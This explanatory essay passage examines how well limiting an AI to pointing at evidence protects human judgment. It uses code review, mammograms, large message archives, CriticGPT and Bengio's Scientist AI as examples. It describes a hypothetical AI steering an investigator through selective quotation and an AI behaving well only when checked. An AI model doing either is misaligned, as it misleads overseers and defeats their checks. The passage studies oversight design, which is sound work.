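Restricting AI to pointing protects judgment best when the overseer can check both what the AI shows her and what it leaves out. A programmer reviewing a 40-line function can test each of the AI's comments, then read the rest of the code herself. A false comment wastes some of her time, and she can still find a bug that the AI missed. Mammogram readers are in nearly the same position because they can see the whole image, though they may stop searching it carefully.

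An investigator with a million internal company messages can confirm that each one the AI quotes is real, but she can't read all the others. The AI can therefore steer her by choosing what to quote, without stating a conclusion or a falsehood. Random checks help if the evidence is spread widely. If 60% of the messages contradict a claim, a random sample of 100 will contain a majority against it about 97% of the time. But if only ten messages matter, a sample of that size will miss all of them about 99.9% of the time. She would then need an opposing AI with a reason to find them, or a search method that the first AI doesn't control.

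Sometimes the overseer can't judge even the evidence the AI shows her. Some of the contractors in the CriticGPT study didn't know the programming libraries involved, and a generalist may not know what an unusual test result implies. If the AI points to that result, she can see that it exists but has to trust the AI that it matters. She might learn how often the AI has been right on questions that people could later settle. But that record may not predict its accuracy on harder questions, and it wouldn't help her detect an AI that behaved well only when people could check.

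Bengio and colleagues try to make the AI itself trustworthy, so that less depends on the overseer. They would train Scientist AI on an objective whose single best solution is the correct probabilities given the data, and they expect more computing power to bring it closer to that solution. Their paper is a research plan, and the AI's trustworthiness would depend heavily on how close real training came to that solution.

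If the AI's probabilities were reliable, hiding them from a user who couldn't work them out would remove the most useful part of its output. If they were unreliable, showing the user only the evidence wouldn't help much, because the user couldn't judge it. Banning the AI from acting would still let the user reject its advice and give them time to consult someone who knows more.
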